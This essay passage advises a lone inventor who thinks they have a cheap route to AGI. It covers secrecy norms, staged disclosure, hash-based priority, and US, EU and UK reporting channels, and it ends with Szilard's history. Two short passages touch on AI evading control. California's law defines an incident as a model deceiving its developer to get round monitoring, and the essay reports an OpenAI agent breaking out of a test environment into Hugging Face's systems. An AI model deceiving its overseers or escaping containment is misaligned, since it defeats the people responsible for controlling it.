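But acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done much good if people had always followed it. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways already hold people back, so more conformity would mostly slow progress.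 Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. They add that science now rewards people for being first, so the old pressure to conform may have weakened.

The post accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but argues that its harms are widely understood and that well-meaning loners are at most a minor factor. A cheap path to AGI would need the same caution. People disagree far more about how harmful it would be, and the curse matters most when there is such disagreement. One commenter advised people to form their own view of the world, but to consult several other views before doing anything important.

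### The debate about keeping quiet

A LessWrong user who thought that existing technology could be combined into an AGI within three to five years asked whether the design was too dangerous to share. The user suggested discussing it covertly with AI safety researchers, who could check whether it was feasible and start working out how to control it. That work would be much easier than preparing for an AI of unknown design.

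Several people agreed on starting with private conversations. One conversation could correct a mistaken idea before its inventor spends years and $2.5 million of somebody's money on it. One of these people overlooked that benefit when deciding to say nothing about their own theories of what AI still lacked. They saw nothing to gain, because sharing the theories would speed up AGI if they were right and make little difference if they were wrong.

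Another commenter thought the idea was probably wrong, but warned that if it was right, other people already had it or soon would. At least 95 percent of them would do nothing about it, but eventually one of the rest would publish it, try to build it, or mention it to somebody who would. The inventor therefore had limited time to act and might get no warning before it ran out.

How long the inventor's silence can keep the idea from being used depends heavily on how many other people have it. If, for illustration, 20 others have it and each has a 5 percent chance of acting on it in any given year, the chance that none of them acts is 36 percent over one year and 13 percent over two. If nobody else has it, nobody else will act on it for as long as the inventor stays silent. The inventor cannot count these people but can make a rough guess. If the method combines two popular recent papers, many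 others have probably thought of it, but a method that came out of an unusual hobby may have occurred to nobody else.

The same commenter pointed out that disclosure cannot be undone but is probably the main option the inventor has. Advisers who don't have the full facts will probably give wrong advice. The inventor also has to choose the right advisers, because people who work on AI safety disagree about what a safe AI would be and how to get one. Even a competent, kind adviser might do something with the method that the inventor would hate.

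A more sceptical commenter told the person with the design to build it, arguing that a scaled-down version would be safe if it had little compute and no access to important systems. The commenter also argued that anyone who could not build it was not at the top of the field, so their design was probably wrong and safe to publish. Others replied that people might learn little about a large version from a small one, and that somebody who saw the small one working could scale it up. They also saw no point in publishing an idea if the person who had it was sure it was wrong.

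The sceptic's rule is reasonable for a design that exists only on paper. The inventor in the running example has built the small version and lacks only the money for the large one, so the rule does not settle that case.

In a separate discussion of what to do after building a general intelligence, the advice was to email one person at each of up to three leading safety organisations. The email should give exact figures that few cranks could supply, including test scores at several model sizes, the compute budget and what happened during training. It need not explain how the system works.

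### Two organisations that kept research secret

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked mainly on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend. MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

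MIRI could not predict what an insight would lead to. Some insights might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation without speeding it up. MIRI would want to spread those widely. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Publishing an insight like that might speed up AI years later. MIRI had also noticed that its researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. But it expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

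Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the private research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then the executive director, was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy kept away outsiders who might have found a flaw sooner, though there is no sign that it caused the failure. Most of the institute's other research was still secret by default. In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and communications over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

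The AI company Conjecture wrote more detailed rules in July 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* justifies them with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent.

Conjecture's policy required staff to class each project as secret, private or public. Each secret project had a list of the people who knew about it and a list of any facts they could mention more widely. A private project was open to certain groups, which might include other organisations. Staff were to share secrets by talking rather than writing where possible, and to remember that Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history. The policy counted code or theories that made training faster as hazardous. It also counted it as hazardous to let outsiders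 know that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for speeding up training, since that would draw attention to the technique. By this standard, everything about the inventor's project would be secret.

Conjecture's policy allowed a private project to be published only if everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The company had not yet confirmed who the outsiders would be when it released the policy. One reader objected that decisions by consensus are slow and that outsiders can take months over what should take days. This reader also worried that the chief executive, as the only person who knew every secret, would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, a problem that a lone inventor has from the start.

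Conjecture recognised that keeping secrets is stressful and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak them. It considered giving a secret project a trusted person for emotional support, who would know the project's outline but none of the technical details. The inventor should also have someone like this, preferably someone who would notice if the inventor stopped sleeping.

### Staged disclosure

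The inventor could use staged disclosure, which means revealing the idea in steps and giving more detail only after somebody has judged the previous step.

The inventor first writes a one-page summary of the results that leaves out the method. It includes the definition of AGI they are using, the numbers of parameters, training tokens and operations, and the result that would show the claim was false. It also includes the results of the baseline comparison at all three model sizes, with the number of runs at each. The page should not go on a website, because revealing that a large saving may be possible is itself a hint.

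Next the inventor chooses one named reader rather than a general inbox, because they cannot know who reads an inbox. A good reader can judge training experiments, has no use for the method, and will say so plainly if the work is bad. A university researcher who studies how models improve with size would suit better than an employee of an AI company, who may have a duty to pass useful ideas on to the company. Before sending anything, the inventor should ask whether the person is willing to look at a confidential claim, because some people will not want the responsibility. An interested reader can question the model remotely before learning anything about the method.

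Before revealing any of the method, the inventor asks the reader to sign a confidentiality agreement. It can identify the secret by the hash of a file, so that the text of the agreement reveals nothing about the method. It should exempt anything the reader already knew or later discovers independently. It should also allow the reader to warn a government, since otherwise the inventor could use it to silence the one other person who understands the danger. A lawyer should check the wording. The agreement mainly gives the inventor the right to sue after a leak, which helps little if the method has spread, and an inventor with no money may be unable to sue. It is most useful for showing an honest reader what they must not repeat.

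The inventor then reveals the details in stages. The reader might first watch a small training run on the inventor's computer and choose the test questions, then read an explanation of the method, and only then receive the code and try to repeat the result alone.

| Step | What the reader receives | What the reader can check | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results page | Scores, sizes and compute | Whether the comparison makes sense | That a large saving may exist |
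| Questions to the model | Answers only | Whether the scores are genuine | Roughly how good the model is |
| Supervised run | A view of training, without the code | Whether the stated compute was enough | Some clues about the method |
| Written method | The idea | Whether it is new and plausible | The idea |
| Code | Everything | Whether the result repeats elsewhere | Everything |

Most claims should fail early. In the earlier example, about one in 1,000 people whose idea passed a hard test was right. If a good reader can spot nine in ten of the false claims from the results page and a few questions, about 100 false claims remain alongside the true one. If the supervised run then eliminates nine in ten of those, a surviving claim has about a 1 in 11 chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but they show why the order matters. Nearly everyone who is wrong finds out before explaining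 the method to anyone, and someone who is right has told one person.

The inventor should add a second reader only when the first cannot answer a particular question. If each reader has a 5 percent chance of leaking the method, the chance of a leak is 14 percent with three readers and 40 percent with ten. The inventor also needs to decide beforehand what will end the process. Otherwise, the inventor can easily dismiss each sceptical reader as the wrong one and look for another.

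### Proving priority with a hash

Fear of losing credit is a common reason for publishing too early. Seventeenth-century scientists dealt with it by publishing their discoveries as anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke printed the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, the Latin statement of his law of springs. Publishing a cryptographic hash of a written description is a much better way to prove later who had the idea first without revealing it now.

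The procedure is the same as for the preregistered predictions, except that the file holds a full description of the method, the inventor's name and a long random number. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the file into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

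The inventor then publishes the string somewhere that gives it a date they cannot alter, such as in a printed newspaper notice or on a public blockchain, a shared record whose old entries are extremely hard to change. If a company announces the same method in 2028, the inventor can release the file, and anyone can check it against the string to confirm that the file existed in 2026.

A published hash proves only that the file existed by the date of publication. It does not show that the method works or that the inventor thought of it, since a thief could hash a stolen file. It also gives no patent rights, and applying for a patent carries a risk of its own, because a government can order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The inventor should keep untouched copies of the file on two drives, since even opening and saving it in a word processor may change the hash. The hash can be published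 without explanation, and labelling it "proof that I have solved AGI" would draw the attention that publishing only a hash is supposed to avoid.

### Approaching an AI company

An AI company has the chips and staff to test the claim quickly, and OpenAI seemed to promise help in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it said that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting" the project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

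The AI company VERSES tried to use this clause on 19 December 2023 with a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, addressed to OpenAI's board. *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* quoted the promise and said that VERSES qualified. It also quoted Sam Altman, who had recently told an audience in Cambridge that AGI would need another breakthrough beyond large language models.

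VERSES said it had made that breakthrough in active inference, an approach to AI based on the work of its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference system keeps explicit beliefs about the world and updates them as new information arrives. VERSES wrote in the letter that its agents matched and often surpassed the best deep learning systems while using orders of magnitude less data. The letter included no test scores, no comparison readers could check and no description of what had changed. Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, noted on the day that it offered few technical details.

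VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* later defended the claim at greater length. Much of the work was still in progress, and the evidence consisted of "promising preliminary results", which the company would publish over the following year along with tests on industry benchmarks. VERSES also argued that AI research should aim for a network of many specialised agents rather than AGI in the sense of one system that people can use for everything.

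This was a weak case for invoking the clause. The letter left out OpenAI's suggested trigger of better-than-even odds within two years, and it did not show that VERSES was that close. It described the company as still in the early stages of development. The two years after the letter was sent ended in December 2025, and the systems that people now argue about calling AGI are descended from the language models VERSES thought insufficient. VERSES may still have been right that active inference has advantages, but it was asking a competitor to change course because of a result that nobody outside could examine. The inventor's comparison at three model sizes would cost $1,650 and give a company more to check than the letter did.

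The promise is now in doubt. OpenAI's website still carried the charter, including the clause, in June 2026, but the company had published a new statement of principles in April. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that the new statement did not mention stepping aside for another project. In it, OpenAI did say that it expected to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

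Even if the clause still applies, it gives the inventor very little to rely on. OpenAI would judge whether a project was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, and would negotiate what its assistance would involve. The clause also concerns a rival that is close to building AGI first. An inventor with one small model and a cheaper training method looks more like a source of useful ideas, which a company could use without needing the inventor.

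Large companies often won't sign confidentiality agreements for unsolicited ideas, because their own staff may be working on something similar. An inventor who still wants a company's opinion can send the results page to one named member of its safety team and ask whether the company would agree to terms before seeing more. If the company refuses, the inventor should assume it will use anything else they send.

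## Government offices that accept warnings

The inventor has a good reason to tell a government once an outsider has repeated the result. In the hypothetical figures used earlier, ten false claims pass a supervised training run for every true one. If fully repeating the work from the code rules out nine of those ten, the method has about an even chance of being real, which justifies an official's time.

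No government appears to run an office for private individuals who think they have found a dangerous way to build AI. Several offices accept reports about AI from the public, but they deal with harm that has already happened or with companies that have broken a law. The government institutes whose staff could judge such a claim work mainly with AI companies and advertise no way for the public to warn them.

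### Whether the inventor has to report

Some developers must tell a government about a large model even if they think it is safe. These duties depend mainly on training compute, and the inventor's planned large run would use 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Legal category | Threshold in operations | The large run compared with it | Cost of reaching it at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model (EU) | 10²³ | 12 times as much | $210,000 |
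| Presumed systemic risk (EU) | 10²⁵ | 12 percent | $21 million |
| Frontier model (California, New York, Illinois) | 10²⁶ | 1.2 percent | $210 million |

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, sets California's threshold and counts both the first training run and any later fine-tuning toward it. A single person who starts a run of that size becomes a "frontier developer" and must report serious incidents, although the law's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The inventor's run is far too small to fall under these rules.

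The EU's thresholds are lower. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider must document it, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The provider must then also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

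A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Developers normally plan their compute before they start, so this deadline can fall well before training ends. The inventor's large run would stay below this threshold but exceed the lower one twelvefold, so an inventor who offered the finished model in Europe would take on the duties for general-purpose models.

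The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. An inventor who trained the large model and kept it on a private cluster would therefore probably have no obligations to the Commission.

Thresholds like these work badly for a discovery that reduces the computation needed for training. If the method really cuts it by a factor of 100, the inventor's large model would be about as capable as one that a company trained in the usual way with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but only the company's would count as a frontier model in California. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the models above it. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models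 from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further laws.

SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments from anyone, including individuals, until 1 June 2026. The department warned people not to include confidential information, since it might publish every response with the sender's name. A comment is a safe way to argue that compute thresholds will fail if training needs much less compute, because the argument does not depend on having a method for achieving this. The department may invite comments again in 2027.

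### California's portal

Members of the public and developers can confidentially report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model.

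SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

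An idea that has harmed nobody fits none of these. Deception of a developer can count even if nobody is injured, but a frontier model must have done the deceiving. The definition of catastrophic risk is no broader, covering only a foreseeable risk that a frontier developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The inventor is not a frontier developer and would not become one by training the 100-billion-parameter model.

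Even a real escape by an AI may not qualify as an incident under California law. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, this would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The inventor's training method and $250 prototype are far from being an incident.

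Cal OES must review the reports that developers send and "may review" those from the public. The law sets no deadline for reviewing a public report and does not require a reply. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymized annual summary.

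Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) noted that the transparency measures stop short of full public visibility, which helps an inventor who wants confidentiality. However, the exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", and a letter about an idea may not qualify. Unless another exemption applied, a journalist who requested the letter might get it. An inventor who uses the portal anyway should state plainly that no incident has happened and leave out anything that would be dangerous if published.

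### New York's two channels

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's financial regulator, will administer it. Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened a portal for developers on 10 November and that the public will also be able to report suspected incidents to the office.

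New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a report to include the same four items as in California. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes a nearly identical definition of a critical safety incident, so the inventor's warning does not meet the definition in New York either. The main difference is the deadline for developers to report an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, DIGIT can also choose whether to review reports from the public. DIGIT can share reports with other government bodies, and incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The RAISE Act does not apply to academic research at accredited New York universities, so one of them could repeat the inventor's experiment at any size without having to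 report to DIGIT.

The state's attorney general runs a separate whistleblower portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the office invited AI company employees "and others with information about possible violations" to use it. In November the attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*.

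But the inventor isn't accusing anyone of a violation. The portal would be useful if, for example, a company learned the method, used it in a frontier model and then hid an incident involving that model. Illinois has passed a similar law, but developers there don't have to report incidents until 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### The EU's reporting tools

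The AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, has opened three reporting channels, each for a different group of people (CADE, *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*).

Any person or organisation can use the complaint tool. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, give contact details, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They receive a reference number. The AI Office keeps the complaint confidential and tells the complainant if the complaint falls outside its remit. With the complainant's consent, it may refer the matter to a national authority.

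The tool covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) for which the AI Office alone is responsible. It excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models, including assessing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing a model against theft. So somebody who thought a company had skipped the risk assessment for a powerful new model could not use the tool to complain. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain about some of these breaches through a separate channel.

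The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports about general-purpose models. Users get a secure inbox where they can follow their report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are. But the European Commission limits the tool to people with a professional connection to a provider of such a model or of an AI system that the AI Office oversees.

The inventor cannot properly use any of these tools, because they do not build products on another company's model and have no professional connection to a provider. Anyone can fill in the complaint form, but the inventor would have no infringement to describe. At most, they could expect a reply saying that the matter is outside the AI Office's remit, whereas the American states do not promise a reply.

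The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute. The inventor cannot issue an alert but could write to a panel member who studies training methods. An alert has to concern a particular model, so the panel could do little about a method that exists only on paper.

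### The American and British testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looks like the natural place to write to. Its staff evaluate leading AI models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they work with the defence department and the intelligence agencies. It has a new name, which is also the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

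NIST describes its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. The page with that description gives a contact for journalists but no form or address for warnings from the public. In December 2025 CAISI posted a form, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, for people interested in jobs, guest research or collaboration.

The centre also concentrates on "demonstrable risks" from commercial systems. The inventor has no commercial system, and a 1-billion-parameter prototype probably cannot demonstrate any of the relevant dangers, because the worry is about what a model 100 times larger would do. A staff member might still find the training result interesting, so the inventor would do better to write to a named researcher than to the director. The director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST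 took over temporarily, according to Lau and colleagues.

That month, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. It is meant to help federal agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators find and fix these flaws. It does not deal with new ways of training AI, but it might become relevant if the inventor's model started finding software flaws.

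The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the UK government, is probably the office whose work best matches the subject of such a warning. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before their release and informs British and allied policymakers about new capabilities. Its researchers study how well AI systems can do AI research, copy themselves and evade control, the abilities an inventor would fear in a much larger model. The institute's description of its work does not mention any way for the public to report a danger.

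The practical way to reach either institute is through a personal introduction. The university researcher who repeated the result may know someone on the staff, and an email from the researcher would be much easier to take seriously than one from a stranger.

### Why whistleblower laws miss outsiders

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish somebody for reporting a danger, so they do little for an inventor with no employer. California's SB 53 is narrow even for people inside AI companies. It forbids a frontier developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer qualifies, but an accountant who hears about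 the danger does not, although California's general whistleblower law may protect the accountant for reporting a violation. SB 53 would not protect an inventor's assistant who reported the project, because the inventor is not a frontier developer.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026 and that it was still pending in November.

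Grassley's bill would protect the inventor only if they worked for an AI company, perhaps as a contractor helping it repeat the result. SB 53 would not protect a contractor, since it covers only employees. The researcher who checks the inventor's work may need protection more than the inventor does. The law might not help this researcher if the university that employs them objected to their contacting the government about somebody else's secret.

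An outsider can still write to any office, but using the word "whistleblower" brings no special protection and may mislead the official into looking for an accused company.

### Bills and proposals for new channels

Congress is considering several proposals to collect more reports about AI. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. This might help an outsider, depending on who may report and whether an "incident" can include something that has not happened yet. The House version of the annual defence bill, which passed 216 to 212 that month, would have the Pentagon set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections.

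The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after Warner's bill, would require companies that train frontier models to report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As it stood in September, the bill would also have replaced the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. It would also create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department, which might give people like the inventor a more obvious office to write to, but the reporting duties would still fall on companies.

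In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes connecting existing offices by having states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would save companies and officials some duplicate work, but it would do little for a member of the public whose report nobody had reviewed.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published proposal to what the inventor needs. It adapts a practice from computer security, in which people who find a software flaw tell the software's maker or a coordinator privately before the public learns of it. A government coordinator would receive evidence that an AI model had a dangerous ability, judge how serious it was, and pass important reports to the agencies best placed to respond, so that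 they had as much time as possible before the ability spread.

This would be a big improvement on a form that requires an incident date, because it covers abilities that have not yet hurt anyone. But it still suits people who have seen a model do something dangerous. The inventor has only a training method and an extrapolation, and testing the extrapolation means building the model they fear. A coordinator that wanted such warnings would have to accept evidence about how fast models improve with size, as well as evidence about what a finished model can do.

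### A one-page notification

The inventor therefore has to write an ordinary letter. The first copy should go to a named technical employee at the national institute that tests AI. If the inventor lives in an EU country without such an institute, it should go to the AI Office. The letter should fit on one page and make sense to an official who has never trained a model.

For the running example, suppose the inventor has measured the compute saving directly at the two smaller sizes. The standard method would need runs costing about $250 and $2,250 to match models that cost $2.50 and $22.50. Doing the same for the 1-billion-parameter model would cost $25,000, so the inventor has compared the methods there only at equal compute. The letter might read:

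> Dear Dr [name],
>
> I am a programmer in [town] and do not work for an AI company. I may have found a way to train language models with about a hundredth of the usual computing power. I have not published it. [Name], of [university], has repeated the result independently from my code and is willing to talk to you on [number].
>
> My largest model has 1 billion parameters and cost about $250 to train, using 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At 100 million and 300 million parameters, the standard method needed about 100 times as much computation to reach the same scores. At 1 billion I have compared the two only at equal computation, where my method did much better.
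>
> I think there is about an even chance that the saving is real. It may also disappear in larger models. If it does not, somebody could train a 100-billion-parameter model for about $2.5 million, and I am worried that it could do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. I have no evidence that the models I have trained are dangerous. Nobody has been harmed.
>
> I have no plans to publish the method, and I will not train the larger model before independent specialists have reviewed the risks.
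>
> Could someone on your staff who has trained language models speak to me for 30 minutes? I would also like to know how to send you confidential information safely. I have left the method out of this letter for that reason.
>
> I have not written to any other government office. I will telephone on [date] to check that this has arrived.
>
> [Name, address, telephone number]

The letter states its claim in the second sentence because some readers will stop there. It contains one small request that a junior official can grant without a minister's permission. It also separates two uncertain claims that inventors tend to merge, that the method saves compute and that a large model trained with it would be AGI. An official who accepted the first but doubted the second could still have a good reason to call.

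The letter should leave out the code and any hint of how the method works, including the names of papers it builds on, because an official may forward it to colleagues. Sending technical details to a foreign government may also break export controls. The letter still has to mention the hundredfold saving, or nobody could tell why the method matters.

The message should also leave out chatbot transcripts, predictions about the end of the world, comparisons with famous scientists and requests for money. A threat to publish if nobody replies would turn a technical question into a police matter. The inventor should avoid attachments, since a careful official will not open a file from a stranger. The inventor can hold the test results until somebody asks for them.

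An official who receives the letter would probably first check whether anybody is in immediate danger, because that would call for the police or another emergency service. Nobody is in this case, so the official would next check whether the office has any responsibility for the subject. Cal OES and DIGIT probably don't, and would file the letter or forward it to another agency. A testing institute might, and its official would then look for an easy way to find out whether the claim deserves an expert's time.

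Suppose an office gets 1,000 letters a year from people who think they have invented AGI. One person could read them all in 83 hours, spending five minutes on each. Having an engineer spend two days on each would take 2,000 working days, or about nine people working all year. The office can therefore examine only a few claims properly and has to choose them based on the letters alone.

The most useful line in this letter for the official is the telephone number of the researcher who repeated the result. The official can look up the university, confirm the number with its switchboard, and ask the researcher what they did and whether they believe the result. If the researcher says they only read a summary, the official can stop there. If they say they ran the code on their own machines with their own test questions and got the same answer, the official has a reason to ask an engineer to call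 the inventor.

No matter how good the method was, a letter without such a person would probably go unanswered, as most of Brooks's messages did. If the inventor has telephoned and still heard nothing after a month, they can reasonably send the same page to a second office, after changing the sentence that says they have written to nobody else.

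## How governments answered the physicists who warned of the atomic bomb

In the 1930s the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was in much the same position as the inventor. He had no regular job for much of the decade, believed he had found the principle of a very powerful weapon, and warned two governments about it. The British army turned him down, the British navy filed his idea away, and the United States set up a committee that granted $6,000. His letters and many of the replies survive, so this is the best-documented case of its kind.

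### A patent for a reaction nobody had seen

In September 1933 Szilard, who had left Germany that spring, read in a London newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, had called industrial atomic energy "moonshine". Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way to produce it. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, the four would release eight, and so on. After 80 steps there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had recently read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he saw at once that a chain reaction might make such bombs possible.

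Szilard did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium because he was misled by an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium. He wanted to pay somebody to test all 92 elements, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 this would cost. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England" and might do better in Russia.

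Szilard began filing patent applications in March 1934. In one, he introduced the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface.

Much of the rest was wrong. Szilard relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons stuck together. In one example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and gives off a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and gives off a double one. The number of particles never grows, so the reaction could not explode. In another version, beryllium gives off two separate neutrons, but that reaction uses energy. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium as possible materials, but Szilard removed the passage.

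Under British law at the time, Szilard could keep the patent secret only by assigning it to the government. He first approached the army, explaining his ideas to its director of radiological research at Woolwich on 27 September 1935. The War Office (1935) replied on 8 October that it saw "no reason to keep the specification secret". According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936. It paid Szilard nothing, and the patent stayed secret until 1949.

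On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits in two. Szilard heard about it in January and telegraphed the Admiralty on the 26th to cancel his withdrawal.

The historian Alex Wellerstein defends the War Office's scepticism. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that people in 1934 and 1935 saw Szilard, "perhaps accurately", as "kind of a crank". The patent depended on a process that nobody had observed, and no experiment supported Szilard's speculations. Wellerstein also doubts that Szilard was a good enough experimenter to have discovered fission even with more money. Fermi's team in Rome was already causing fission in 1934 but did not recognise it.

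Szilard wrote that he wanted the patent secret because he knew what a chain reaction would mean. Wellerstein thinks Szilard also hoped that military experts would have to examine the idea and might then pay for research. If he had only wanted secrecy, he could have kept the idea to himself. The inventor with an apparent path to AGI has better evidence than Szilard had in 1935, because somebody else has repeated the result. But an official who gets a letter from either of them has to judge it by what is known at the time.

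### The attempt to withhold fission results

Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if each splitting nucleus released new neutrons. Szilard wanted to find out whether it did, and to have anyone else who learned the answer keep it secret. When he proposed this to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

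On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was likely to do the same experiment, and said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed what happened next from the physicists' papers and interviews. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. Szilard's cable did not come for eight weeks, and the French assumed he had dropped the idea.

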